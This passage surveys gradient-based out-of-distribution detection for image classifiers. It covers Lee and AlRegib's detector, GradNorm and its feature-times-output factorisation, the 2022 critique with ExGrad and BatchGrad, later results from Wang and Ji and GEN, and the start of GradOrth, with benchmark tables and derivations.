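Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a DenseNet. The gradient detector's weak point was again TinyImageNet with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, where it scored 96.4% and a tuned version of the Mahalanobis score reached 99.5%. TinyImageNet resembles CIFAR-10 in the types and sizes of its objects, and they concluded that the difference in gradient size between ID and OOD images shrinks as the OOD images become more similar to the training data.

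The 2023 work tested this on harder OOD sets, namely CIFAR-100 and new versions of the resized ImageNet and LSUN photographs that avoid artefacts from the original resizing. The table gives the AUROC in percent for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD set | MSP | Mahalanobis, tuned | Energy | Gradient norms with trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.5 | 97.1 | 95.7 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet, original resizing | 91.5 | 99.7 | 85.0 | 96.9 |
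| LSUN, original resizing | 92.1 | 99.9 | 92.4 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet, new resizing | 89.6 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| LSUN, new resizing | 89.9 | 91.7 | 87.9 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 83.3 | 85.8 |

Changing only the resizing lowered the gradient detector's AUROC by almost 8 points on both ImageNet and LSUN. Much of its earlier success on these sets may therefore have come from image-processing artifacts. The detector did worse than MSP on CIFAR-100, which is the closest of these sets to a test of new classes alone. The gap was larger with the DenseNet, where the detector scored 82.1% and MSP scored 87.9%.

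Lee and AlRegib's own tests on corrupted images also suggest that the detector responds to image quality. It separated clean CIFAR-10 test images from mildly noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded versions with an AUROC of at least 99.8%. All of these images are in-distribution by the usual definition.

### Training on the OOD data

The small classifier in step 5 learns from labelled ID and OOD examples. The 2020 and 2022 experiments used 40% of the gradient lists from the ID and OOD test sets for training, 40% for validation and 20% for testing. The detector that scored 99.8% on SVHN had therefore trained on gradients from thousands of SVHN images, while MSP and energy used no SVHN images for training. Huang and colleagues object that such a detector can overfit to the OOD set it trained on and does not suit real deployments. On CIFAR-100, the gradient detector scored lower than MSP even though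 it had trained on gradients from CIFAR-100 images.

Training the detector on labelled examples also makes it harder to tell how much the gradients contribute. A neural network trained on labelled house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs could presumably learn to tell them apart using many kinds of measurement. The follow-up work plots gradient norms beside activation norms, but training the same small classifier on each would be a fairer comparison.

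Lee, Lehman and colleagues tested whether their detector transfers to unseen anomalies, using adversarial images rather than OOD datasets. They trained it on one type of attack and tested it on others, with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was between 90% and 98% on five other attacks that make small changes to the pixels. It transferred poorly to "semantic" attacks, which replace an image with its photographic negative. The AUROC there was 60.5%, compared with 90.2% for a detector trained on those negatives.

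Huang and colleagues trained Lee and AlRegib's detector on ImageNet images, with uniform random noise in place of OOD data, and tested it on the four standard ImageNet OOD sets. Its average FPR95 was 70.2% and its AUROC was 78.3%, close to MSP's 77.0% and 79.3%. GradNorm reached 54.7% and 86.3% on the same network. The noise-trained detector did better than GradNorm only on Textures, with an FPR95 of 43.4% compared with 61.4%, perhaps because surface patterns resemble noise more than photographs of plants or scenes do.

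The software library pytorch-ood implements a version that has no trained classifier and adds up the squared norms of all layers. Its documentation, in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*, warns that this version tends to have an AUROC of about 50% when the ID and OOD datasets are similarly complex. It attributes the poor performance to the sum discarding differences between layers, which the trained classifier can use.

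### GradNorm

GradNorm computes a score directly from the gradient, without a second classifier or any OOD data. It remains a common baseline, including in recent work such as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) and *DAVIS* (2026).

Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. GradNorm measures the divergence between the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and the classifier's prediction p:

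KL(u ‖ p) = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ − log K

The first term is the cross-entropy with a uniform target. The second is a constant, so it does not affect the gradient. GradNorm takes the gradient of this loss with respect to the last layer's weights W and adds up the absolute values of its entries:

S(x) = ‖∂KL(u ‖ p)/∂W‖₁

Because the last-layer gradient is an outer product, this norm splits exactly into a feature factor and an output factor:

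S(x) = Σₖ Σⱼ |pₖ − 1/K| · |hⱼ| = (Σⱼ |hⱼ|) · (Σₖ |pₖ − 1/K|) = ‖h‖₁ · ‖p − u‖₁

Huang and colleagues derive this factorisation and interpret it as evidence that the gradient combines information from the features and the outputs. Critics in 2022 read it as a reason to skip computing the gradient, since the forward pass already supplies both factors.

The output factor is closely related to MSP. The entries of p − u add up to zero, so the positive ones account for exactly half of the L1 norm:

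‖p − u‖₁ = 2 Σ (pₖ − 1/K), summed over the classes with pₖ > 1/K

If only the predicted class has a probability above 1/K, this equals 2(maxₖ pₖ − 1/K) and ranks images exactly as MSP does. With 1,000 classes, 1/K is 0.001, so several classes usually have probabilities above it and the two rankings can differ.

The next table gives both factors for the toy inputs. Its last column shows the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient when the target is the predicted class instead of the uniform distribution.

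| Input | ‖h‖₁ | ‖p − u‖₁ | GradNorm | Norm with predicted class as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 4 | 1.13 | 4.53 | 0.80 |
| B (OOD) | 3 | 1.13 | 3.40 | 0.60 |
| C (OOD) | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

GradNorm ranks the three inputs correctly, and any threshold between 3.40 and 4.53 accepts A and flags the other two. The output factor gives C a low score because its prediction is undecided. A and B have the same prediction, so only the feature factor separates them, and A scores higher because its features add up to 4 and B's to 3. If B's feature vector were (2, 0, 4) with the same prediction, its L1 norm would be 6 and B would score 6.80, well above A.

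### Why the two expectations differ

Lee and AlRegib's intuition is reasonable when the target is the predicted class, because training has usually fitted the network to predict that class for ID images. A uniform target reverses the expectation, because the network would have to unlearn its confident predictions on ID images.

Huang and colleagues compared the two targets on ImageNet. As expected, ID images tended to have smaller gradients than OOD images with the predicted class as the target, and larger ones with the uniform target. But the predicted-class gradients were nearly useless for detection. On SUN, they had an FPR95 of about 94.8%, close to the 95% expected from a score that carries no information. The uniform target had an FPR95 of 46.5%.

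The toy table suggests why reversing the sign does not make the two targets equivalent. With the predicted class as target, a smaller norm should indicate an ID image, but A has a larger norm than B because its features are larger. Confidence shrinks the gradient of an ID image and larger features increase it, so the two effects partly cancel. With the uniform target, confidence and larger features both increase the gradient.

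The norm for the predicted class can still be useful for other tasks. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025) describes GDScore, a 2024 method that uses this norm to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled test images. Accuracy depends on whether predictions are right, not directly on whether the images come from known classes.

Lee and AlRegib's all-ones label is harder to place, because it gives different gradients depending on how the network turns logits into probabilities. If the probabilities come from softmax, then qₖ = pₖ and their loss is

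L = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

This is GradNorm's loss without the constant, so every weight gradient in the network is the same for both methods. The last layer should then produce larger gradients for ID images than for OOD images, the opposite of what Lee and AlRegib expected.

Binary cross-entropy more often uses a sigmoid, which converts each logit separately as qₖ = 1/(1 + exp(−fₖ)). The derivative with respect to fₖ is (qₖ − 1)/K, which is close to zero only if class k has a high logit. Suppose a confident ID image has one logit of 9 and nine logits of −1, and an OOD image has ten logits of 0. The absolute errors |qₖ − 1| add up to 6.6 for the ID image and 5.0 for the OOD image. If all ten OOD logits were −1 instead, their errors would add up to 7.3. Which image has the larger total depends on the absolute level of the logits, so a sigmoid does not guarantee larger last-layer gradients for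 OOD images either.

Lee and AlRegib's detector can succeed in any of these cases because it keeps each layer's norm separate and learns from examples which combinations indicate OOD images, so it does not need OOD gradients to be larger. The 2023 follow-up supports this explanation by comparing labels on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing the all-ones label with the predicted class changed the AUROC from 99.90% to 99.84% on SVHN, and from 96.9% to 95.1% on ImageNet with the original resizing. The same kind of replacement left GradNorm, which has a fixed direction and no training step, almost unable to detect OOD images from SUN.

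The conflict appears within the pytorch-ood library. Its simplified version of Lee and AlRegib's method uses softmax, so its gradient is exactly K times the gradient of GradNorm's loss. A large norm counts as a sign of OOD data in this detector, but as a sign of ID data in the library's separate GradNorm implementation (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl*), which reverses the sign. Although the detectors also summarise the gradient differently, one is likely to do badly as a direct score where the other works well.

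### GradNorm on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a 101-layer ResNetv2 trained on ImageNet-1k. Each cell of the table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both in percent. The table also includes results for each of GradNorm's two factors used alone as a score.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 64.9 / 88.5 | 65.3 / 85.3 | 73.0 / 81.4 | 80.9 / 75.8 | 71.0 / 82.7 |
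| Feature factor ‖h‖₁ | 77.8 / 74.3 | 61.9 / 78.7 | 76.4 / 72.8 | 67.8 / 72.8 | 71.0 / 74.7 |
| Output factor ‖p − u‖₁ | 66.1 / 88.5 | 69.5 / 83.1 | 76.0 / 79.0 | 81.1 / 76.1 | 73.2 / 81.7 |
| GradNorm | 50.0 / 90.3 | 46.5 / 89.0 | 60.9 / 84.8 | 61.4 / 81.1 | 54.7 / 86.3 |

GradNorm lowered the average FPR95 by 16.3 points compared with energy, the best earlier score in this test. Neither factor alone beat energy, so the gain came from multiplying them. The feature factor had an AUROC well above 50% on every set, which confirms that ID images had larger feature vectors in this network. The output factor did slightly better than MSP.

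On iNaturalist, which contains few mislabelled ID objects, GradNorm outperformed energy by 14.9 points of FPR95 but only 1.8 points of AUROC. Most of the improvement was on the least typical ID images, which determine the FPR95 threshold.

Results were similar with a DenseNet. Its average FPR95 fell from 51.3% with energy to 41.0% with GradNorm, while its average AUROC rose only from 87.3% to 88.1%. On Places, GradNorm had a lower FPR95 than energy but also a lower AUROC.

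Results on the CIFAR datasets were more uneven. With a 20-layer ResNet, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 28.4% for CIFAR-10 and 56.1% for CIFAR-100, compared with 39.7% and 70.6% for energy. It was nearly perfect on cropped LSUN, with an FPR95 of 0.2% for CIFAR-10 and 1.1% for CIFAR-100, but on photographs from Places its AUROC was 5 and 7 points below energy's.

### Layers, norms and temperature

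The factorisation applies only to the last layer, so gradients from earlier layers could contain information that the two factors lack. Huang and colleagues therefore computed the same L1 norm for different parts of the ImageNet network. The table shows averages over the four OOD sets.

| Weights included | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Block 2 | 74.3 | 76.6 |
| Block 3 | 71.7 | 78.1 |
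| Block 4 | 65.1 | 85.1 |
| All layers | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| Last layer only | 54.7 | 86.3 |

The last layer did best, and including all the others raised FPR95 by almost 15 points. The full network's gradient had an FPR95 of 69.4%, barely better than the energy score's 71.0%, and its AUROC was lower. The earlier layers may still contain useful information, because a single sum gives the most influence to layers with many weights or large gradients and discards the gradient's direction and the pattern across layers.

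The choice of norm mattered even more. Switching from L2 to L1 lowered the average FPR95 by 22 points, more than GradNorm's lead over energy. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, gave an average of 76.8%, close to MSP, and the largest absolute entry alone gave 83.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that L1 works best because it counts all entries equally, while the other two emphasise the largest ones. The same factorisation holds for all three norms, so they differ only in how they measure the feature vector and the distance from uniform.

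On Textures, replacing the L1 norm with an exponent of 0.8, which gives small entries more influence, reduced FPR95 from 61.4% to 33.4%, but it made detection worse on the other three sets. GradNorm has no setting to tune once the norm and layer are fixed. However, the comparisons that favour the L1 norm and the last layer use the same four OOD sets as the main results, so the main results may be somewhat optimistic. The DenseNet and CIFAR tests are a partial check on this, since they use the same norm and layer with different networks or data.

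Changing the softmax temperature is an independent check of the factorisation. As T falls towards zero, softmax puts all its probability on the predicted class. The output factor is then 2(1 − 1/K) for every image, so only the feature factor can affect the ranking. At T = 1/16, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 70.95%, almost exactly the 71.00% of the feature factor alone.

Very high temperatures hurt about as much, with an FPR95 of 70.9% at T = 1024. Huang and colleagues explain that the prediction becomes nearly uniform and the output factor approaches zero. But shrinking every score by the same proportion would leave the ranking unchanged, so the explanation needs one more step. For large T, the softmax formula gives

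pₖ − 1/K ≈ (fₖ − f̄)/(KT)

where f̄ is the average logit. GradNorm then ranks images by ‖h‖₁ · Σₖ |fₖ − f̄|, which measures how widely the logits spread around their average and no longer how confident the prediction is. This spread works less well on average, though a milder T = 2 gave nearly the same FPR95 as T = 1 and did better on SUN and Places.

### Dependence on the network

Huang and colleagues also compared ResNetv2 networks of different depths and widths. The second number in each name below is the layer width as a multiple of the standard width.

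| Network | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, ×1 | 56.9 | 84.2 |
| 101 layers, ×1 | 55.8 | 84.6 |
| 50 layers, ×3 | 61.7 | 81.9 |
| 152 layers, ×2 | 61.8 | 81.3 |
| 101 layers, ×3 | 66.2 | 78.9 |

The 101-layer network of standard width appears to be the one in the main results, although the FPR95 listed there is 54.7% rather than 55.8%. Tripling its width raised FPR95 by more than 10 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that having too many parameters makes the gradients of ID and OOD images harder to tell apart. They report only GradNorm for these networks, so it is unclear whether other scores would also perform worse.

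Lee, Lehman and colleagues found a larger dependence on the network in their 2023 tests. They ran GradNorm on four classifiers, each with six OOD sets. The table shows the AUROC ranges of GradNorm and MSP over those sets.

| Training data | Network | GradNorm | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet | 97.3–98.1 | 81.3–94.8 |
| SVHN | DenseNet | 37.7–42.5 | 91.4–94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 58.9–70.4 | 87.7–93.5 |
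| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 68.1–88.8 | 87.9–93.5 |

On the DenseNet trained on SVHN, GradNorm was worse than chance for every OOD set, so the OOD images tended to have larger gradients than the SVHN images. MSP worked well on the same network, and with only ten classes, GradNorm's output factor ranks images much as MSP does. If the comparison used the last layer, as Huang and colleagues recommend, the feature factor must have reversed the ranking, so the OOD images must have had considerably larger feature vectors than the SVHN images.

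The two groups also obtained very different results for the same pair of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, GradNorm's AUROC was 96.7% on Huang and colleagues' 20-layer ResNet and 59.4% on Lee, Lehman and colleagues' 18-layer ResNet. The networks differ in design and training despite their similar names, and differences in implementation may also have contributed to the gap.

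## The 2022 critique: features and outputs without gradients

GradNorm's score is the size of the feature vector times the prediction's distance from uniform, both of which are available from the forward pass. Huang and colleagues took its success as a sign that gradients carry useful information about OOD inputs. In 2022 Igoe and colleagues argued instead that GradNorm and other successful gradient scores work because they combine features with outputs, so a detector doesn't need to compute gradients.

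They also rejected the intuition behind Lee and AlRegib's detector, which they call the feature-extraction hypothesis. Most of a deep network extracts features, and in a well-trained network this part should already work for familiar images. According to the hypothesis, an image that requires a large change to the weights must therefore be new to the network.

### ExGrad

To show that nothing is special about GradNorm's loss, Igoe and colleagues built another gradient score. GradNorm averages the gradients for all possible labels, with equal weights, and then takes the norm of the average. ExGrad (from "expected gradient norm") takes the norm for each label first and then averages the norms, weighting each label by its predicted probability:

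ExGrad(x) = Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ log pₖ‖₁

The order matters because gradients for different labels partly cancel when averaged as vectors. If the weights are the predicted probabilities, they cancel completely: Σₖ pₖ∇ log pₖ = Σₖ ∇pₖ = 0, because the probabilities always add up to one.

For the last layer, ExGrad has a short formula. The gradient of log pₖ is (eₖ − p)hᵀ, where eₖ has a 1 for class k and zeros elsewhere. The entry of eₖ − p for class k is 1 − pₖ, and the absolute values of the other entries also add up to 1 − pₖ. The L1 norm of the whole gradient is therefore 2(1 − pₖ)‖h‖₁, and averaging over the labels gives

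ExGrad(x) = 2‖h‖₁ · Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) = 2‖h‖₁ · (1 − ‖p‖²)

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. Each term pₖ(1 − pₖ) is the variance of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability pₖ, so the output factor adds up the uncertainty about each class. Without the formula, ExGrad would need a separate gradient for every class.

The trace of the Fisher matrix has the same output factor as ExGrad and the same problem. For a confident ID image, the output factor and the feature factor push the score in opposite directions. The next table shows this for the toy inputs. A high ExGrad value is supposed to indicate an OOD image, whereas a high value in the last column indicates an ID image.

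| Input | ‖h‖₁ | 1 − ‖p‖² | ExGrad | ‖h‖₁ · ‖p‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 4 | 0.185 | 1.48 | 3.26 |
| B (OOD) | 3 | 0.185 | 1.11 | 2.45 |
| C (OOD) | 3 | 0.620 | 3.72 | 1.14 |

ExGrad correctly ranks C as the least familiar input but wrongly ranks B as more familiar than A. Multiplying ‖h‖₁ by ‖p‖² instead gives the right order, because both factors are large for A.

### Tests on small datasets

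Igoe and colleagues took three pretrained classifiers from a public library, one each trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They tested each classifier on images from the other two datasets, which gives six pairings, with 10,000 test images from each dataset. They compared seven gradient scores, each computed from the last layer and from all layers, with the output factors of GradNorm and ExGrad used alone. The table gives the mean AUROC in percent over the six pairings.

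| Score | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 norm of the average gradient, labels weighted by p | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Average L1 norm, labels weighted equally | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Average squared L2 norm, labels weighted equally | 88.7 | 86.7 |
| GradNorm | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| Sum of squared L2 norms, labels weighted by log pₖ | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| Average squared L2 norm, labels weighted by p | 91.9 | 92.1 |
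| ExGrad | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| ExGrad's output factor, no gradient | 93.3 | – |
| GradNorm's output factor, no gradient | 93.5 | – |

The two scores that use no gradient ranked highest. Using all layers instead of only the last improved three of the seven gradient scores, by at most 1.1 points, and made the other four worse.

The score in the first row is the average that cancels completely, so it should be exactly zero for every image. Its AUROC of more than 70% must come from rounding errors or some detail of the implementation. In the second row, the last-layer score is 2‖h‖₁ times the average of 1 − pₖ over all classes. That average is always 1 − 1/K, so the score ranks images by ‖h‖₁ alone. This score therefore tests the feature factor by itself, although Igoe and colleagues do not present it that way.

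The next table shows how the factors interact in individual pairings. All figures are AUROCs in percent. GradNorm and ExGrad use the last layer, and the log-weighted score uses all layers.

| ID → OOD | ‖h‖₁ | GradNorm's output factor | GradNorm | ExGrad | Log-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST | 60.6 | 81.1 | 73.5 | 84.0 | 71.0 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 81.7 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
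| MNIST → SVHN | 93.9 | 99.0 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 99.3 |
| MNIST → CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 99.5 | 94.8 | 99.5 | 91.9 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 → MNIST | 88.6 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 94.7 |

On five of the six pairings, the feature factor separated the datasets less well than the output factor, and the product of the two also did worse than the output factor alone. The exception is CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where GradNorm and ‖h‖₁ alone both reached 99.5%.

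The best scores have similar mean AUROCs, but each score's AUROC varies much more between pairings, with a standard deviation of about 6 points for the output scores and 5 for ExGrad. Much of that spread comes from one difficult pairing, SVHN against MNIST, so it is more informative to compare the scores on each pairing. GradNorm's output factor beat the all-layer version of ExGrad on five of the six pairings. However, the comparison covers only three networks, all trained on ten classes.

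The choice of datasets is a bigger problem. OOD is usually defined by class, and MNIST and SVHN both show the digits 0 to 9, so two of the six pairings contain no OOD images. The test counts it as a failure when a house-number classifier confidently and correctly recognises a handwritten 7. Without these two pairings, the log-weighted score from all layers averages 95.6%, just ahead of 95.1% for GradNorm's output factor. The last-layer version of the log-weighted score averages only 93.1%, so the gradients of earlier layers seem to help. This is weak evidence for gradients, because the score was picked from fourteen gradient scores after seeing the results, but the original ranking isn't strong evidence against them either, because it depends on two doubtful pairings.

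### Feature norm times energy on ImageNet

The critique is more convincing on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' 101-layer ResNetv2 and the four standard OOD sets. They tested four output terms, each alone and multiplied by ‖h‖₁. One of them, which they call VarSum, is one minus ExGrad's output factor, 1 − Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) = ‖p‖², so higher values indicate ID inputs. The table gives the mean AUROC in percent.

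| Output term | Small datasets, alone | Small datasets, times ‖h‖₁ | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, times ‖h‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.2 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 91.0 | 89.6 | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| VarSum | 93.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 74.8 |
| Distance from uniform | 93.5 | 90.6 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

Multiplying the distance from uniform by ‖h‖₁ gives GradNorm, which scored 86.4% on ImageNet. Multiplying the feature norm by energy scored 87.9% and beat GradNorm on all four sets, by 2.3 points on Places, 2.0 on SUN, 1.3 on iNaturalist and 0.6 on Textures. The lead is small, but matching GradNorm without a gradient would be enough to support the argument.

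Energy is computed from the logits in the forward pass, so it also reflects their absolute level. GradNorm cannot use that level because the gradient of a softmax loss does not depend on it.

Igoe and colleagues then replaced ‖h‖₁ with other norms. With an exponent of 0.3, which gives small features more influence, feature norm times energy reached 91.7%, the best of 48 combinations of 12 norms and four output terms. They chose this combination using the same OOD sets on which they report results, and they acknowledge that the comparison "is not exactly fair". The 87.9% for the plain L1 norm is the better figure to compare with GradNorm.

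ExGrad scored only 69.4% on ImageNet, well below MSP. Igoe and colleagues were unsure why ExGrad and VarSum did so badly there, but suspected the large number of classes. The opposing factors are enough to explain ExGrad's result. Its output factor alone reached 79.9%, slightly better than MSP, and multiplying by ‖h‖₁ lowered the score by more than 10 points. Dividing by ‖h‖₁ would make the two factors agree, and in the toy example it ranks A, B and C correctly.

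The result for VarSum times ‖h‖₁ needs a different explanation, because both factors should be higher for ID images. The product's AUROCs on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures were 74.8%, 78.7%, 72.9% and 72.9%. In Huang and colleagues' test of the same network, ‖h‖₁ alone scored 74.3%, 78.7%, 72.8% and 72.8%, so multiplying by VarSum seems to have had almost no effect. One possible cause is a scaling error. If the calculation averaged pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the 1,000 classes instead of summing it, VarSum would lie between 0.999 and 1 for every image. VarSum alone would still rank the images in the same order, but multiplying ‖h‖₁ by it would change almost nothing. The results on the small datasets also fit this explanation, since the product's mean of 86.5% is close to the 85.0% of ‖h‖₁ alone.

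Outputs alone were no longer enough for larger tasks. Igoe and colleagues link this to overconfidence, which tends to be worse in large networks with more parameters than they need.

### BatchGrad and the feature-extraction hypothesis

The feature-extraction hypothesis assumes that fitting an unfamiliar image requires new features. Igoe and colleagues object that reducing GradNorm's loss does not require new features. The loss depends only on how far the prediction for one image is from uniform, and it places no constraint on any other image. A network could therefore reduce it without learning anything about what the image shows.

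They designed BatchGrad to make the task more demanding. It adds the log-probabilities of the correct labels for one training image from each class before taking the gradient:

BatchGrad(x) = Σₖ pₖ ‖∇(log pₖ(x) + Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ))‖₁

Here xᵢ is the training image from class i and yᵢ is its label. The network now has to fit the new image while still classifying the training images correctly, which should require useful features. If gradients reveal missing features, BatchGrad should work better with all layers than with the last layer alone. Instead, its mean AUROC was 78.7% with all layers and 92.5% with only the last. Igoe and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis does not explain the success of gradient detectors.

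The averages hide a sharp split between the networks. All figures are AUROCs in percent.

| ID → OOD | All layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 92.2 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| MNIST → CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 50.5 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 → MNIST | 50.2 | 92.1 |

On the SVHN and MNIST networks, the two versions performed about equally well. The difference in their averages comes entirely from the CIFAR-10 network, where the version with all layers was at chance. ExGrad with all layers reached about 92% on the same network, so the network's deeper gradients contained a usable signal, and adding the training images removed it. Perhaps the training images had much larger gradients there than the test image. If the detector uses the same training images every time, their contribution is the same for every test image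 and would obscure the differences between test images.

The last-layer results are also nearly identical to those of ExGrad, which suggests that the training images hardly affected that layer. BatchGrad was meant to pose a harder learning problem, but it either changed very little or obscured the signal. The experiment does not support the feature-extraction hypothesis, but it is only weak evidence against it. Lee, Lehman and colleagues still argued in 2023 that gradients capture anomalies better than activations do.

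### Later tests of the argument

Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, gave ExGrad a theoretical motivation. They wanted to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, in a single trained network. One sign of this uncertainty is that small random changes to the weights change the prediction a lot. They proved that, for small weight changes, this effect is at most the average gradient norm in ExGrad times the average size of the weight changes.

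They also developed an extended version, REGrad, which weights each label by the square root of its probability and uses squared L2 norms. The full method gives later layers more weight and averages the gradients over several slightly noisy copies of the image. The next table compares it with ExGrad, GradNorm and GradNorm's output factor (AUROC in percent). Wang and Ji treated a large GradNorm value as a sign of an OOD image, the reverse of its intended use, so the GradNorm results in the table have the sign corrected.

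| ID → OOD | Output factor | ExGrad | REGrad, full method | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → Omniglot | 97.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 83.5 |
| MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 89.0 | 88.9 | 92.3 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → LSUN | 90.0 | 88.2 | 91.1 | 89.4 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 91.1 | 75.5 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 90.4 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 50.4 | 80.0 | 88.1 | 89.3 |
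| CIFAR-100 → LSUN | 41.7 | 76.9 | 79.1 | 72.5 |

The first six rows confirm the critique's results on small tasks, since the output factor beat ExGrad in five of them. On CIFAR-100, the output factor fell to chance or below, while ExGrad remained useful. Wang and Ji define ExGrad's gradients over all the network's weights, so the last-layer formulas do not explain its advantage on CIFAR-100.

This is the best evidence against a strict version of the critique, but the comparison contains no score that multiplies features by energy, the combination Igoe and colleagues found necessary on their own harder task. The output factor also fails unusually badly here. In *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023), plain MSP reached 75.4% against SVHN on a different CIFAR-100 network.

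Much of REGrad's lead over ExGrad comes from favouring later layers. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, the new label weights raised the AUROC from 80.0% to 81.4%, favouring later layers raised it to 87.3%, and the noisy copies added less than one percentage point.

Behpour and colleagues also reran the code for ExGrad and GradNorm. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ExGrad averaged 75.1%, GradNorm 87.3% and energy 86.2%, so ExGrad's weakness there is not limited to one network. But on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, ExGrad reached 89.2%, compared with 88.8% for GradNorm and 81.2% for energy. The CIFAR-100 result is hard to reconcile with the last-layer formulas. If ID images had longer feature vectors and this lifted GradNorm above the output scores, it should also have hurt ExGrad. The two scores may have used different layers or signs.

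On ImageNet, even a score computed from the outputs alone can do well. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, wanted a detector for classifiers that reveal nothing but their predicted probabilities, and based it on a generalised form of entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is:

S(x) = −Σₖ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ

With γ = 1, this is ExGrad's output factor with the sign reversed. Lowering γ makes the score more sensitive to small departures from complete certainty. With many classes, random variation in hundreds of tiny probabilities can then dominate the sum, so GEN includes only the classes with the highest probabilities. GEN improved average AUROC across six ImageNet classifiers by at least 3.5% over earlier post-hoc scores. On the Swin transformer, its AUROC was 97.3% on iNaturalist and 89.4% on Textures, compared with 95.2% and 82.8% for energy. A score closely related to ExGrad's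 output factor can therefore detect out-of-distribution inputs well without using gradients or a feature norm.

The feature norm has proved less dependable. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives the usual reason for expecting it to work, which is that cross-entropy training favours long feature vectors for training images because longer vectors produce larger logits. It also warns that unrecognisable or adversarial images can activate the same features. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports measurements that violate the basic assumptions of feature-norm detectors and suggests that such detectors may need specially trained networks. A score that multiplies by ‖h‖₁ therefore shares one of GradNorm's weaknesses, even though it avoids the backward pass.

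### How far the argument reaches

The argument holds exactly for the last layer, because h, p and the chosen target determine the whole gradient matrix. Any norm, angle or projection computed from that matrix therefore adds no information beyond the forward pass. Gradients may still lead to a useful way of combining h and p, as in GradNorm.

Earlier layers are different. In any fully connected layer, the gradient for one image is still an outer product, as Behpour and colleagues note. Its L1 norm is ‖δ‖₁ · ‖a‖₁, where a is the layer's input and δ is the error from the later layers. The forward pass supplies a, but computing δ requires backpropagation because it depends on how all the later layers respond to small changes. In a convolutional layer, the gradient is the sum of one such product for each position in the image, so its norm does not factorise this way.

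In the critique's experiments, adding these layers to a gradient norm brought little or no benefit. Huang and colleagues found the same on ImageNet. But a single norm over all layers is a crude summary, and the log-weighted score and Wang and Ji's CIFAR-100 results suggest that deeper gradients sometimes help. Dauncey and colleagues summarise the critique as the view that most of the information can be recovered from the layers' representations. This view goes beyond the experiments, which used only the size of the final feature vector and the outputs.

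The critique also does not cover ODIN's perturbation. Igoe and colleagues mention ODIN among the gradient methods but do not test it. The perturbation uses an input gradient that passes through every layer, so the last-layer formula does not apply. On some CIFAR-10 tests, the perturbation removed about half of the errors left after temperature scaling.

Igoe and colleagues also did not test the direction of gradients in earlier layers, since all their scores are built from norms. Two images can have gradients of equal size that would change quite different weights. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to the earlier work on gradient norms. Igoe and colleagues do accept that gradients may contain useful information, and claim only that existing methods had extracted nothing that was not easier to get in other ways.

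## GradOrth, 2023: projecting the gradient onto an in-distribution subspace

The scores in the 2022 critique measure only the size of a weight gradient. GradOrth (Behpour et al., 2023) also uses the gradient's direction. It finds a limited set of directions typical of ID images and measures how much of a test image's last-layer gradient lies along them. In the paper's experiments, GradOrth made fewer errors on average than GradNorm and the best forward-pass detectors tested.

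These directions are computed from features, even though the method is usually described in terms of gradients. GradOrth's score, like any score computed from the last-layer gradient, reduces to quantities from the forward pass.

### Orthogonal projection

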